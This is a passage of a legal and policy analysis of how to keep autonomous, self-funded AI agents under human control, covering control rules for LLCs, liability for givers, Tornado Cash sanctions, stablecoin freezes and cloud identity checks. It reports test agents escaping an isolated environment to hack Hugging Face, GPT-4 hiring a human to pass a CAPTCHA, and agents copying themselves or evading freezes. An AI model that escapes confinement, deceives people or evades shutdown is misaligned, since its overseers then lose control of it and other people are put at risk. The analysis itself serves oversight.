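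The Declaration covers only agents with "exclusive dominion" over something like a private key. That exclusive control also prevents a court from collecting a judgment, so the agents that qualify for recognition would be hard to hold to account. An agent's promise to answer for its conduct would be more credible if the agent had to leave a deposit that a court could seize.

### What would close the route

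A legislature could apply the rule in Delaware's draft that a company with no member dissolves to every LLC, whatever the operating agreement says. It would also have to require every chain of ownership to end with a living person, to stop companies from owning each other in a circle.

That second rule would be too broad, because charities and foundations often have no owners, and a trust set up to keep an agent running has a trustee in charge instead. A better rule would require that at least one identified person can overrule the software and recover the company's assets, and that no agreement can remove this power or set voting rules that make it impossible to use. The state would need to know who that person is and require a replacement when the person dies or resigns. Every state would have to adopt this rule, or Congress would have to impose it nationally, because a founder can choose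 the most permissive state. How far one state can refuse to recognize another's companies is a separate constitutional question.

Such a law would stop an honest founder from walking away, but it could not ensure that the person in charge pays attention. Quinn describes Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco where an AI agent called Luna chooses the stock, sets prices and hires employees. If the people behind a shop like this stopped reading the agent's reports, the company's documents would not change. A founder could also pay a stranger $50 a month to be the responsible human without ever logging in.

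The legislature could require actual supervision, but it would then have to say how much. A director who approves 400 of an agent's recommendations a day without reading them is not supervising it, while one who reads a monthly summary and once cancelled a bad contract may be supervising it quite well. Many businesses already let software set prices, order stock and trade shares without anyone checking each decision. A rule strict enough to catch the paid stranger would probably catch some of these businesses too.

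## Laws that would forbid or penalise the giver

No country or American state appears to have made it a crime to give money or resources to an AI agent. The four nonpersonhood laws and the Ohio bill do not penalise givers. According to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), a law firm's overview from November, there is no federal statute on liability for AI agents yet.

Ordinary criminal law still applies to givers. They can't legally use an agent's wallet to hide assets from creditors or launder stolen money, or pay an agent to defraud people. Paying for fraud would be a crime even though software can't be a criminal, because federal law also punishes anyone who willfully causes an act that would be a crime if they did it themselves. Existing law therefore covers a giver who wants the harm, but not one who just wants the agent to keep running and doesn't much care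 what it does.

Legislators who wanted a law to cover people who give money or resources to autonomous AI agents could model it on the laws on terrorist financing, economic sanctions, or lending a car to someone who is drunk.

### Material support

Since 1996 it has been a federal crime to knowingly give "material support or resources" to a foreign terrorist organisation. Once the secretary of state has put a group on a public list, anyone who knowingly gives it money, equipment, lodging, training or almost anything else except medicine and religious materials faces up to 20 years in prison. Prosecutors must show that the giver knew the group was on the list or knew that it engaged in terrorism, but not that she wanted to help it commit violence.

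Congress ignored the giver's motive because money is fungible. A donation to a group's hospital frees other money for weapons. This reasoning applies quite well to agents, since a gift meant for an agent's poetry also pays for the server it uses to send phishing emails.

The terrorist list is harder to adapt to AI agents. A terrorist group usually keeps its members and reputation during the months officials take to list it, whereas an agent can start a copy with a new wallet in minutes. If the list contains only wallet addresses, it will soon be out of date, and if it also covers "successors", a giver may be unable to tell whether an agent is one. Officials would also list only agents that had already attracted attention, and by then someone might have given them enough money to run for five years. The existing list covers only foreign groups, and Congress has never created an equivalent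 for domestic ones.

An older statute, from 1994, does not rely on a list. It punishes people who provide support knowing or intending that someone will use it for particular terrorist crimes. A version for agents could punish anyone who funds an agent knowing that it will commit fraud or break into computers. This would be precise, but it would add little to existing law.

### Tornado Cash

Economic sanctions also start with a list. Once the Treasury has listed a foreign person or group, Americans may not pay it, trade with it or give it anything, and they must freeze any of its property they hold. A willful violation can lead to 20 years in prison. The Treasury can also fine people who did not know they were dealing with a listed party, so sanctions are stricter than the material-support law.

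In August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a service on the Ethereum blockchain that hides where coins came from. A user deposits a fixed amount, such as 10 ether, into a shared pool and keeps a secret note. Later she uses the note to withdraw the same amount to a new address, without revealing which deposit was hers. The pools are smart contracts, and in 2020 the developers permanently gave up their power to change most of them.

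The Treasury said that people had laundered more than $7 billion through the service, including $455 million stolen by North Korean hackers. The larger figure seems to have counted every deposit, lawful or not. The listing also stopped Americans from using Tornado Cash for ordinary privacy, such as donating to a cause without showing the recipient their other transactions. Pranksters then used the service to send tiny amounts of ether to celebrities' public wallets. The celebrities couldn't refuse the transfers, and had technically received money from a sanctioned source. The Treasury said it would not prioritise such cases. Agents can't refuse transfers to their wallets either, and people have sent Truth Terminal memecoins it didn't request, so a law shouldn't penalise an operator merely because his agent received something.

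Six users sued the Treasury with funding from Coinbase. They lost in a Texas district court in 2023, but the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, ruled for them in November 2024 in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*. The statute behind the sanctions lets the president block "property". The court reasoned that property must be something a person can own, and that an owner can keep other people out. Nobody, including the developers, could keep anyone out of the unalterable pools, so the court concluded that nobody owned them.

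The Treasury's regulations define property to include contracts and services, but the court held that the pools were neither. A contract needs two parties who agree, and here there was only a user and some code. The code was a tool that someone might use in providing a service, not a service itself. The court accepted that North Korean hackers could keep using the pools and said that it was up to Congress to change the law.

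The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list in March 2025, citing the novel legal questions the case raised. The next month the district court declared the listing unlawful and barred the Treasury from enforcing it. In August 2025 a New York jury still convicted Roman Storm, one of the service's founders, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, though it could not agree on charges of money laundering and sanctions violations.

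Under *Van Loon*, sanctions could still apply to an agent's bitcoin, since people can own bitcoin. But if someone endowed an agent through an unalterable smart contract that released $500 a month, the Treasury could not block the contract itself, at least in those three states. The more completely people give up control over a thing, the stronger the argument that it is no longer property, so a law that works by blocking property is weakest against arrangements that nobody can undo. A ban on giving avoids this problem because it applies to the giver while she still has the money.

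### Why emergency powers don't cover a domestic agent

Most American sanctions, including those on Tornado Cash, depend on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. The president must first declare an emergency over a threat that comes at least in substantial part from abroad. He can then block only property in which a foreign country or a foreign national has "any interest". If an American gives her own bitcoin to an agent that another American runs on a server in the United States, there may be no foreign threat or foreign interest that would let the president block the gift.

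Courts have read "any interest" broadly. In 2002 a federal appeals court allowed the Treasury to freeze the assets of the Global Relief Foundation, a charity incorporated in Illinois, reasoning that foreigners could have a beneficial interest in its money even though the charity was the legal owner. A foreign developer entitled to part of an agent's profits could have a similar interest. Foreign holders of the agent's token might have one too if the token gave them a claim on its wallet, but a memecoin gives its holders no claim on anything. A foreign programmer does not acquire an interest in the wallet by writing open-source code that the agent uses.

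The Treasury would also have to decide whom to list. Sanctions orders generally apply to individuals and entities, such as companies or organised groups. The Treasury could list an agent's operator as an individual and publish the agent's wallet address as his. If nobody runs the agent, it isn't clear who or what the Treasury would list. *Van Loon* doesn't resolve this, because the court decided the case without settling whether Tornado Cash was an entity.

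Congress could pass a separate law without the foreign requirement. That law would create a power to freeze Americans' property at home, and Congress would have to decide who could use that power and how people could challenge it.

### Entrusting money to something unfit to have it

If someone lends a car to a drunk person or a gun to a child, people who get hurt as a result can often sue the lender for negligent entrustment. They must show that the lender knew or had reason to know that the borrower was likely to cause harm. This kind of law doesn't require a list of banned recipients, and the giver is liable only if someone is injured.

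Courts disagree about whether negligent entrustment covers someone who only supplies money. In *Vince v. Wilson* (1989), a Vermont woman had paid for her grandnephew's car, knowing that he had no licence and had failed the driving test several times. He crashed and injured someone, and the state's supreme court held that she could be liable. In 1995 the Illinois Supreme Court held that a father who had co-signed the loan for his son's car was not liable, because he had no right to control how his son used it.

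Under the Vermont rule, a giver who paid for another year of an agent's servers, knowing that the agent had already defrauded people, might be liable. Most givers would know only that agents sometimes misbehave, which probably isn't enough to make them liable. The rule also traditionally covers physical injuries, while an agent is more likely to cause financial losses. Finally, the rule assumes that a person receives the dangerous thing, and no established rule covers funding an agent that nobody runs.

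Operators are easier to sue. Dickinson Wright points to the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, which treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it, so an operator can't argue that the software acted on its own behalf. A 2026 California law, AB 316, rules out a similar defence. According to Mondaq's *California Eliminates The "Autonomous AI" Defense*, anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system can no longer argue that the system caused the harm autonomously, though they can still argue that they could not have foreseen it. It isn't obvious that someone who only sends an agent coins has "used" it.

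A victim who sues for negligence must normally prove that the defendant failed to take reasonable precautions and that this failure caused the injury. Keith (2026), in *Panel*, reports that experts at an October discussion in Washington said liability may be harder to establish if several parties have modified an open model, or if no person intended what the agent did. Many of the agents that hobbyists run fit this description.

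Criminal law is harder still to apply, because it usually depends on what a person knew or intended. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Paul Ohm, a law professor, told a Senate hearing that if the reports on the attack had said "OpenAI employee" instead of "AI agent", they would read like a confession. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Ohm, but also Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, who would not bring a charge under the main federal hacking law as it stands. Prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised, and nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to break in.

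A federal appeals court touched on the same law in August, in a dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity over an agent that shops for its users. According to Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026), the court said that a person, not the agent, accesses a computer. It is difficult to work out which person that is.

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer whom Johnson interviewed, thinks that after several such attacks an AI company can no longer claim it didn't know its agents might do this. That argument is reasonable against a company that builds and tests the models, but much weaker against a stranger who sends an agent $50,000. An offence for givers should therefore depend on something the giver can find out before sending the money, such as whether anyone will be able to get it back, rather than on a crime the agent may commit later.

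### Two draft rules

The giving ban could read as follows:

> 1. Nobody may put assets under an AI agent's control for its own use unless an identified human will be able to recover the unspent part within 30 days. "Assets" includes computing power. Sealing or destroying the last human-held key to the agent's existing assets counts as putting them under its control.
> 2. A person commits an offence only if she knows that an agent will control the assets and that nobody will be able to recover them, or deliberately avoids finding out.
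> 3. The ban does not apply to a fair price for goods or work, to coins on a test network, or to gifts from one person that total less than $1,000 in a year.

The control duty applies to more people and depends less on what they know:

> 1. Anyone who starts or runs an AI agent, or who gives agents $1,000 or more in a year for the agents' own use, must ensure that an identified human can stop each agent and recover its unspent assets.
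> 2. If no human can do both, the people covered by clause 1 are liable for any harm the agent causes, even if they were not careless. Anyone who knowingly removes the last human's power to do either commits an offence.
> 3. A giver meets the duty if an identified operator confirms in writing that he can do both and the giver has no reason to doubt it. Customers who pay a fair price have no duty. An operator is not liable if someone stole the key or the machine despite reasonable precautions and the operator reported the theft promptly.

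The $1,000 and the 30 days are arbitrary, and a legislature could choose other figures.

Some of the wording could come from a bill about shopping agents. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reports that Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act as S. 5051 in July. *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (Goodman, 2026) quotes the June draft, which covers agents that a user authorises in a "transparent, documented, scope-limited, and revocable manner". "Revocable" is close to what both rules require but not quite enough, because a user can revoke an agent's authority to shop for her and still be unable to reach the coins in its wallet.

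### Six cases

| Case | Giving ban | Control duty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A $200 shopping budget on a card | No offence | The shopper complies |
| Andreessen's $50,000 grant | No offence, since Ayrey held the wallet | Ayrey complies; Andreessen needs his written confirmation |
| $50,000 to an agent with a sealed key | Offence if the giver knows | Operator and giver both liable for harm |
| Buying a token from the agent that issued it | Depends on whether the price is fair | Depends on whether the price is fair |
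| $300 to a sealed-key agent for a translation | No offence | Only the operator is liable |
| Running an open model at home for its own ends | No offence while the owner can unplug it | The owner complies until the agent escapes |

The shopping budget is no problem as long as the money is on a card the shopper can cancel. But suppose she puts $200 of stablecoins into a wallet on her laptop, gives the agent access, and then loses her own password. The ban still doesn't apply, because the agent is running her errands, but the control duty makes her liable for any harm it does, even though she was only forgetful and could still close the laptop. An exception for small budgets would protect her, but $200 can keep a cheap agent running for more than a week.

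Whether Andreessen's grant would violate the giving ban could depend on what he believed. A person can usually be guilty of attempting a crime even if the facts make it impossible, as when a pickpocket reaches into an empty pocket. If Andreessen had believed that only the bot could spend the bitcoin, he might have been guilty of attempting an illegal gift to software, although he was actually giving money to Ayrey. A giver would be innocent if an operator had falsely told her that he kept a copy of the key, even if nobody could recover the money. Operators have reasons to exaggerate their agents' autonomy, so a ban on attempts would put admirers who believed them at particular risk. Without a ban on attempts, the police would have to wait until the transfer was complete and irreversible.

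The ban is meant to stop gifts to agents with sealed keys, and the crime might be easy to prove. If the giver checked the processor's attestation first, her record of that check would be strong evidence that she knew the key was sealed.

A conviction doesn't return the money. A devoted giver may accept the penalty, and one who lives abroad and uses a new wallet may never face it. The small-gift exception also leaves a gap, because 51 friends could each send $990 and lawfully give the agent a total of $50,490. But without the exception, a $5 tip could be a crime.

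The control duty adds a second defendant, the operator who sealed the key. If he is dead or bankrupt, the victim can still sue the giver, who may be liable for $5 million of damage after giving $50,000. This would discourage gifts, but it is out of proportion to her part in the harm unless she knew that nobody could stop the agent. A legislature could cap a giver's liability at some multiple of the gift. It could also require operators to carry insurance, which Keith's panel discussed for catastrophic AI risks. Before selling a policy, an insurer would want to know who could switch the agent off, but an operator who planned to disappear wouldn't buy insurance.

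Tokens are the worst fit for both rules. Someone who spends $50,000 on an agent's token may be buying from another trader, in which case the agent may receive nothing. If she buys from the agent's own wallet, the agent gets the $50,000 and she gets a token that may be worthless a week later. Treating the market price as fair would let anyone disguise an endowment as a purchase. Treating memecoins as worthless would make givers of speculators, including many who have never wondered who holds the agent's key. The $1,000 limit is also hard to apply to people who create tokens. A law that valued gifts on the day of transfer might have valued Truth Terminal's multimillion-dollar SCOOP allocation at almost nothing, because the token was new.

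The exception for customers leaves a different gap, because fees can make a sealed-key agent as independent as gifts would. Removing the exception would close this gap, but then everyone who bought a translation would have to investigate the seller. The exception also depends on judging a fair price, which is easy for a translation but nearly impossible for a joke, a picture or a poem. A determined giver could therefore disguise a gift by overpaying for one of these.

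In the last case, a hobbyist downloads an open model, runs it on her own computer and tells it to do as it likes. She gives it processor time and electricity but no money. A machine that draws 300 watts uses about $450 of electricity a year at 17 cents per kilowatt-hour, so even a strict limit on the value of gifts might not cover her. It doesn't need to, because she can switch the machine off. If the agent copied itself to a server she couldn't reach, the control duty would make her liable for whatever the copy did, even if she had no reason to expect an escape. The company that released the model and the people who modified it may have contributed more to the danger, but the draft doesn't mention them.

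The giving ban mostly errs by covering too little, while the control duty covers too many people who did nothing very wrong. A sensible compromise would make operators strictly liable for losing control of an agent, and givers liable only if they knew that nobody had control. Neither rule would cover an agent that earns its own money and whose operator no longer exists.

### Two federal bills

Republican Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri and Democratic Senator Chris Murphy of Connecticut announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on October 1, 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the bill would extend parts of the federal hacking law to operators who knowingly run an agent that "recklessly causes" damage or loss by hacking. Developers would be criminally and civilly liable if they did not put reasonable safeguards in place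 for an agent they knew, or had reason to know, could hack. The federal and state attorneys general could sue to stop either group.

The bill's word "recklessly" is hard for a court to apply to software, because in criminal law a reckless person knows about a serious risk and ignores it. The hacking law already punishes a person who intentionally breaks into a computer and recklessly causes damage. If the bill means that the operator must be reckless, it would be clearer to say so.

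The bill would probably apply to individuals as well as companies. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports that, under the plan Hawley described just before the announcement, users who knowingly deploy an agent and allow it to commit crimes would be criminally liable. The man in Columbus who sealed his agent's key might be liable if it hacked someone. The woman in Dayton who sent it $50,000 neither built it nor runs it, so the bill wouldn't cover her unless she had conspired with him. The bill also wouldn't cover an agent that ran a pyramid scheme without hacking anything.

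The other bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, resembles half of the control duty. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on July 23, 2026. AI companies currently have no duty to keep a way of shutting their systems down, according to a press report from the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026). The bill would require them to be able to stop a model from running, cut off users and shut the whole system down. After a serious incident, the secretary of homeland security could order companies to take these steps. Fines could reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. In August, Lieu said Congress needed to pass the bill this year, according to his office's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be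 passed this year* (2026).

The bill covers only companies that operate an AI system that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, offer it to others through a hosted service or something similar, and, together with their affiliates, earn at least $500 million a year from it. The secretary could change these definitions by rule, but the bill exempts anyone who operates or offers a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use. It therefore doesn't apply to hobbyists or ordinary givers. It also has no provision for recovering an agent's money.

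Incidents that could lead to a shutdown order include a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend. This definition works badly for an endowed agent. If the operator's only instruction was "Live freely", as sami's creator wrote, it is hard to name a goal he didn't intend. The developer presumably didn't intend the agent to run a phishing campaign, but the bill doesn't specify what happens if the developer and operator had different intentions.

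The bill could still affect an agent with a sealed key if the agent rents its model from one of these companies. The company would have to be able to suspend any account that it or the secretary identified as posing a risk of breaking the law or the terms of service. If the agent's account were suspended, the agent would keep its $50,000 but would have to find another model to run on, perhaps an open one on a rented server.

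## Controls at payment firms, stablecoin issuers and cloud providers

Regulators may prefer to act on the firms that handle transfers to agents rather than on the people who give. A firm can suspend an agent's account without working out who gave the agent money, whereas prosecutors who want to punish a giver must find that person and prove what they knew. There are also far fewer of these firms than potential givers, and a bank has an address, a licence it could lose and compliance staff. A bank is probably less willing than a devoted giver to accept a fine for the agent's sake.

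In *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, a post on the Bank of England's staff blog that gives the author's own views, Denton argues that governments could control agents through payments, which are easy to measure and mostly go through a small number of firms that can see and refuse them. Governments have tried to regulate the chips used to train large models for similar reasons. But a trained model becomes more capable when it gets tools, and Denton thinks money may be one of the most important, since an agent with money can hire people, advertise or buy the computing power to copy itself. Governments could also relax limits on agents' spending later if fears about agents turn out to be exaggerated.

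Denton's claim that AI systems can't act at a meaningful scale without financial access is too strong, because the agents that hacked into Hugging Face did so with little need to buy anything. The claim is more plausible for an agent that has to pay for its own server every month.

### Following one gift

Suppose the woman in Dayton sends the $50,000 in stablecoins this time. The man in Columbus has again sealed the agent's key in a processor, and the agent rents its own server.

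A donor starts by moving dollars from her bank to a crypto exchange. US rules in force since 2003 required the bank to collect her name, date of birth, address and an identification number when she opened the account, and then to verify her identity. The bank can refuse the transfer, and it must report suspicious payments of $5,000 or more to the Treasury. But it sees only a customer sending money to an exchange, as millions of people do.

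The exchange must also know who she is. She buys stablecoins and asks the exchange to send them to the agent's address. If the address belonged to a customer of another exchange, the two firms would have to share information about any transfer of $3,000 or more. No firm manages this address, so the exchange has nobody to share the information with. The exchange can look up the address's past transactions on the public ledger and refuse to send the coins, but the ledger doesn't show whether a person or a program has the key. In December 2020 the Treasury proposed making exchanges record the names of people who receive larger transfers in self-custodied wallets, but it never put the rule into force.

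The stablecoin's issuer deals directly with the exchange and perhaps a few hundred other large customers. It has to identify those customers, but does not have to identify the woman or the agent. It can see that 50,000 tokens have arrived at an address and can freeze them there if it has built the usual controls into the token.

Once the tokens are in the agent's wallet, no firm has to identify whoever controls them. The company that wrote the wallet software doesn't hold the tokens and can't stop a payment. Bitcoin has no issuer, so if the woman had sent bitcoin instead, the exchange would have been the last firm able to refuse the transfer.

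The agent then pays for a server. American cloud providers have no general duty to identify their customers, although most ask for a payment card, which is linked to a name. A provider that accepts stablecoins may have only the customer's email address. It can still close the account at any time under its terms of service. It can also see how much processor time the agent uses, but not what the agent is doing if it runs inside a sealed processor.

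The bank and the exchange can therefore identify the woman, and the cloud provider can identify the machine. The payment that connects them is on a public ledger, so an investigator who already suspected this gift could probably trace it in an afternoon by subpoenaing the exchange. Any of the firms would find it much harder to notice the gift and stop it in advance.

### The power to freeze stablecoins

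The *GENIUS Act* (2025), the first U.S. federal law on stablecoins, lets American companies issue them only if they have the technical ability to obey a "lawful order" and do obey it. Such an order can require the issuer to seize or freeze tokens, prevent their transfer or "burn" (destroy) them. After burning tokens, the issuer can create the same number of new ones for the rightful owner, as Tether, the largest issuer, has done for American investigators.

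This makes a stablecoin endowment much easier to reverse than one in bitcoin. The issuer could destroy the agent's tokens and give the woman in Dayton new ones without the agent's key. But she couldn't rely on getting the new tokens within the giving ban's 30-day limit, because she would first have to persuade a court.

The court order might also fall outside the act, which defines a lawful order as a "final and valid" one issued under federal law by a court or an authorised federal agency. The order must identify the tokens or accounts "with reasonable particularity" and be open to review or appeal. State law normally governs disputes over failed gifts. An Ohio court could still use its ordinary powers over an issuer that does business in Ohio, but the issuer would have more grounds to contest the order. An agent that spends money every hour may also have spent much of it before any order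 becomes final.

Issuers must also be able to block transactions that break federal or state law. No law forbids giving money to an agent, so for now an issuer would need another reason, such as fraud, to freeze the woman's gift. A ban on such gifts would give issuers a reason to freeze the tokens, even if courts rarely convicted anyone under it.

The rules implementing these duties are unfinished. In April 2026 the Treasury's financial-crime agency, FinCEN, and its sanctions office, OFAC, proposed standards for issuers. According to the law firm Orrick's summary, *FinCEN and OFAC Propose Rule for Payment Stablecoin Issuers* (2026), issuers would have to check customers and report suspicious activity only for people who deal with them directly, but their duty to block and freeze tokens would extend to later holders. The proposal would also define a lawful order, according to Sullivan & Cromwell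 (2026). An issuer could therefore have to freeze the tokens of someone it never had to identify. That makes sense if a court orders the freeze, but the issuer would have little chance of finding an endowed agent by itself.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued its own final rule on October 21, 2026. The rule covers reserves, redemptions and capital, and takes effect on January 18, 2027, the same day as the GENIUS Act. It leaves money laundering and sanctions to a separate rule, according to National Law Review's *OCC Issues Final GENIUS Act Rule*. In early November, the standards on money laundering and sanctions and the requirements for identifying customers were still proposals, according to Mayer Brown's *OCC Finalizes GENIUS Act Rulemaking* (2026).

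The act also limits who may sell stablecoins in the United States. Exchanges can't offer a foreign company's stablecoin unless the company is able and willing to obey lawful orders. This part of the act exempts direct transfers between two individuals and transactions through a wallet that lets an individual keep custody of her own coins. Read literally, the exemption wouldn't cover a gift to an agent, because an agent isn't an individual. Even so, the limits wouldn't stop the woman in Dayton, because they apply to companies that issue or sell stablecoins and she is giving hers away.

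Freezing also has practical limits. Marino and Juels note that stablecoins remain popular with money launderers even though issuers can freeze them. They add that as more shops and suppliers accept stablecoins, people have less need to exchange them for ordinary money, so exchanges see less of the activity. This already applies in part to agents, since an agent that receives stablecoins and pays its host in them does not need a bank.

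### Anonymous accounts in the European Union

From July 10, 2027, a European Union regulation will ban banks and crypto firms from keeping anonymous accounts. The ban will also cover accounts that hide the customer's transactions, including through coins designed for privacy.

The ban applies only to firms that hold accounts for customers. It doesn't cover companies that sell wallet software or devices but have no access to the coins, or a person or program that holds its own key. An agent with a hosted wallet will therefore need a named customer for the account, but one with a sealed key won't be affected until it deals with a crypto firm.

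Another European rule, in force since the end of 2024, applies when a customer moves more than €1,000 between a crypto firm and a self-custodied wallet. The firm must assess whether the customer owns or controls the wallet. If a customer sends money to an autonomous AI agent's wallet, neither the customer nor anyone else owns or controls it. But the firm doesn't automatically have to refuse the transfer, since customers are allowed to pay others. A further rule would have to specify what the firm should do when nobody owns or controls the wallet.

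Customer identification also has a gap that matters more for agents than for criminals. The man in Columbus could open an account in his own name, pass every check and then let his agent run it. The bank would know whom to call, but because nobody had asked him, it wouldn't know whether he could still stop the agent.

### Renting computers

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers. Providers would have had to collect customers' names, addresses, payment details and phone numbers, and the IP addresses they logged in from. The same rule would have applied to companies that resell American cloud services abroad. A provider with a good programme for detecting abuse could have applied for an exemption.

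The department doesn't appear to have finalised the rule. It was meant to stop foreign hackers from hiding behind American servers, and it relied on the same emergency powers as most sanctions, so it left out American customers. A provider would only have had to establish that the man in Columbus was American.

The proposal also did not address customers that are programs, which are neither foreign nor American. If the man's agent rents a second server for a copy of itself, a sensible regulator would treat the man as the customer. But the provider may not know he exists, and he may be unaware that his agent rented the server. A rule for agents would have to specify whose name goes on the form when an agent fills it in.

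Another part of the proposal required providers to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. It rested on an executive order from 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. That order had set a reporting threshold for models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risks above 10²⁵. These numbers make sense for training but miss agents by a wide margin. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter (one of the numbers that make up the model) for each token, or fragment of a word. Suppose an agent uses a model with 100 billion active parameters and processes 1,000 tokens a second, day and night. In a year it performs about

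2 × 10¹¹ × 1,000 × 3.15 × 10⁷ ≈ 6.3 × 10²¹ operations.

It would take roughly 16,000 years to reach the American threshold and 1,600 to reach the European one.

Lowering the threshold wouldn't help much, because the agent's use of computing power looks like that of a busy chatbot or small research group. A threshold low enough to cover the agent would also cover a large share of all cloud customers. For agents, a rule based on who controls the machine makes more sense than one based on the amount of computation.

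Qu and colleagues recommend that providers instead look for unusual patterns in how customers acquire computing power. For example, an account that opens a new server whenever its balance passes a certain level may belong to an agent that is copying itself, or to an online shop preparing for Christmas. Providers could call the customer in such cases, which would cost little if the cases were rare.

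A hobbyist who runs an open model on her own computer doesn't need a cloud provider. Her internet provider knows her name and address but normally sees only encrypted traffic. Her computer uses less power than a toaster, so the electricity company would have little reason to notice it. That leaves regulators with the shop that sold her the graphics card, but if shops had to identify everyone who buys one, most of the people identified would be people who play video games.

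### Identifying the agent

Banks check the identity of people and companies. Several proposals would also identify agents, so that a shop or bank could tell which agent it was dealing with and who had authorised it.

*Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) gives the example of an agent that buys a shirt after its user told it to find one for under $30 but not to buy it. The retailer has a record of a valid login, the agent's provider has a record of the instruction, and the payment service has a record of the charge. All three records are accurate, but none connects the purchase to the instruction. Luitel proposes that the agent's provider sign a record linking the user, the agent and the task, with limits that other companies' systems can check. Every company involved would store the same task number, and the retailer would have to check the purchase against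 the limits before accepting it. Google's AP2 already does some of this.

The AI AGENT Act, Senator Warner's bill on shopping agents, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) identify or develop standards for proving that a user authorised an agent. NIST had already published a draft paper on the subject in February 2026. Luitel explains that NIST wants to start with agents inside organisations, which can see and control them, and to leave out agents from untrusted outside sources. This is a reasonable start, but it postpones work on nearly all the agents this section covers.

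The shirt system also assumes that someone gave the agent a task. An endowed agent may have no task, and its operator may be dead. Its record would then be empty, except perhaps for a link to the dead operator. If most agents carried proof of who authorised them, though, a shop or cloud provider could refuse those that didn't. Until then, a firm that refused them would turn away many ordinary customers.

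Some identifiers wouldn't help at all. Marino and Juels describe ERC-8004, a proposed Ethereum standard meant to encourage trade between agents by giving them a way to establish trust. A trust record of this kind could show a customer that an agent has completed 500 translations without a complaint, but not who could shut the agent down.

Denton suggests a two-tier financial system that adds rules for agents without reducing people's present freedom. Owners might have to register any wallet an agent controls. Regulators could restrict what agents buy, cap their spending, flag unusual payments and prepare powers to cut agents off in an emergency. Denton is undecided about who should run this. A central bank could hold the emergency powers, for instance, while a consumer regulator kept the register.

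Caps would do little to stop an agent from running, because running one is cheap. Under a cap of $1,000 a month, an agent that costs a dollar an hour could run without interruption and have about $270 left. The cap would do more to prevent the agent from hiring people or starting dozens of copies.

A register depends on operators telling the truth, and some might not. Firms could try to detect unregistered agents, but they could wrongly flag many people. Suppose unregistered agents run 1,000 of an exchange's 10 million accounts, and a test gives the wrong answer 1% of the time. It would correctly flag 990 of the agents' accounts, along with nearly 100,000 run by people, so about 99% of the flagged accounts would be false positives. CAPTCHAs and similar tests can fail by letting agents through. In 2023, GPT-4 got past one by hiring a human through an online marketplace.

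### What the Tornado Cash sanctions achieved

The best evidence on how such controls work against software without an owner comes from the US sanctions on Tornado Cash, which lasted from August 2022 to March 2025. *Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff report, compares activity on Ethereum before and after the Treasury announced the sanctions. Its data run from January 2020 to December 2023, ending before an appeals court ruled against the Treasury.

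The sanctions sharply reduced use of Tornado Cash, with transactions falling by about 72%. Average weekly deposits fell from 1,184 to 307, and withdrawals from 1,093 to 341. The number of new addresses making deposits each week fell from about 297 to about 70. The total value of the project's token, which lets holders vote on changes to the project, fell by 60% within days.

The report doesn't fully separate the effect of the sanctions from other causes. Crypto trading slumped overall in 2022, and the researchers had no similar unsanctioned service to compare with Tornado Cash. Even so, such a sudden and lasting fall is hard to explain without the sanctions. The fall was only partly due to users obeying the law. The main Tornado Cash websites also went offline, which made the service harder to use, and some exchanges blocked transactions involving its addresses.

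The service nevertheless survived. Its privacy depends on how many deposits are in each pool, since a withdrawal could belong to any of the depositors. The researchers found that the pools for deposits of 0.1, 1 and 10 ether held more on average after the sanctions than before. But the pool for 100 ether, which held most of the money, shrank by about 4,300 ether, more than the other three gained together. The comparison also makes the later period look better than it was, because the earlier average includes months when Tornado Cash was new and small. People could still use the service to hide modest sums after the sanctions, but it gave them less privacy for large ones.

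The study's findings on how Ethereum transactions are processed are the most useful for understanding agents. Specialised firms called builders assemble transactions into blocks, and other participants, called proposers, choose which block to add to the chain. Builders can leave out any transaction they choose. At first, many large builders kept including Tornado Cash transactions. In August 2023 a federal judge upheld the sanctions, and by the end of that month builders responsible for 89% of blocks had stopped including them. Titan Builder, which built 10.6% of Ethereum's blocks over most of that year, handled almost all the remaining Tornado Cash transactions that went through large builders.

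Brownworth and colleagues conclude that Ethereum's resistance to censorship is fragile, because so much depended on one builder. But the same figures show that a transaction can get through even if most builders exclude it. Ethereum adds a block about every 12 seconds, so if only one block in ten is open to a transaction, the average wait is about two minutes. That delay could be a problem for a trader, but not for an agent paying its monthly server bill. If Titan had stopped too, a smaller builder could have taken its place, with a longer wait.

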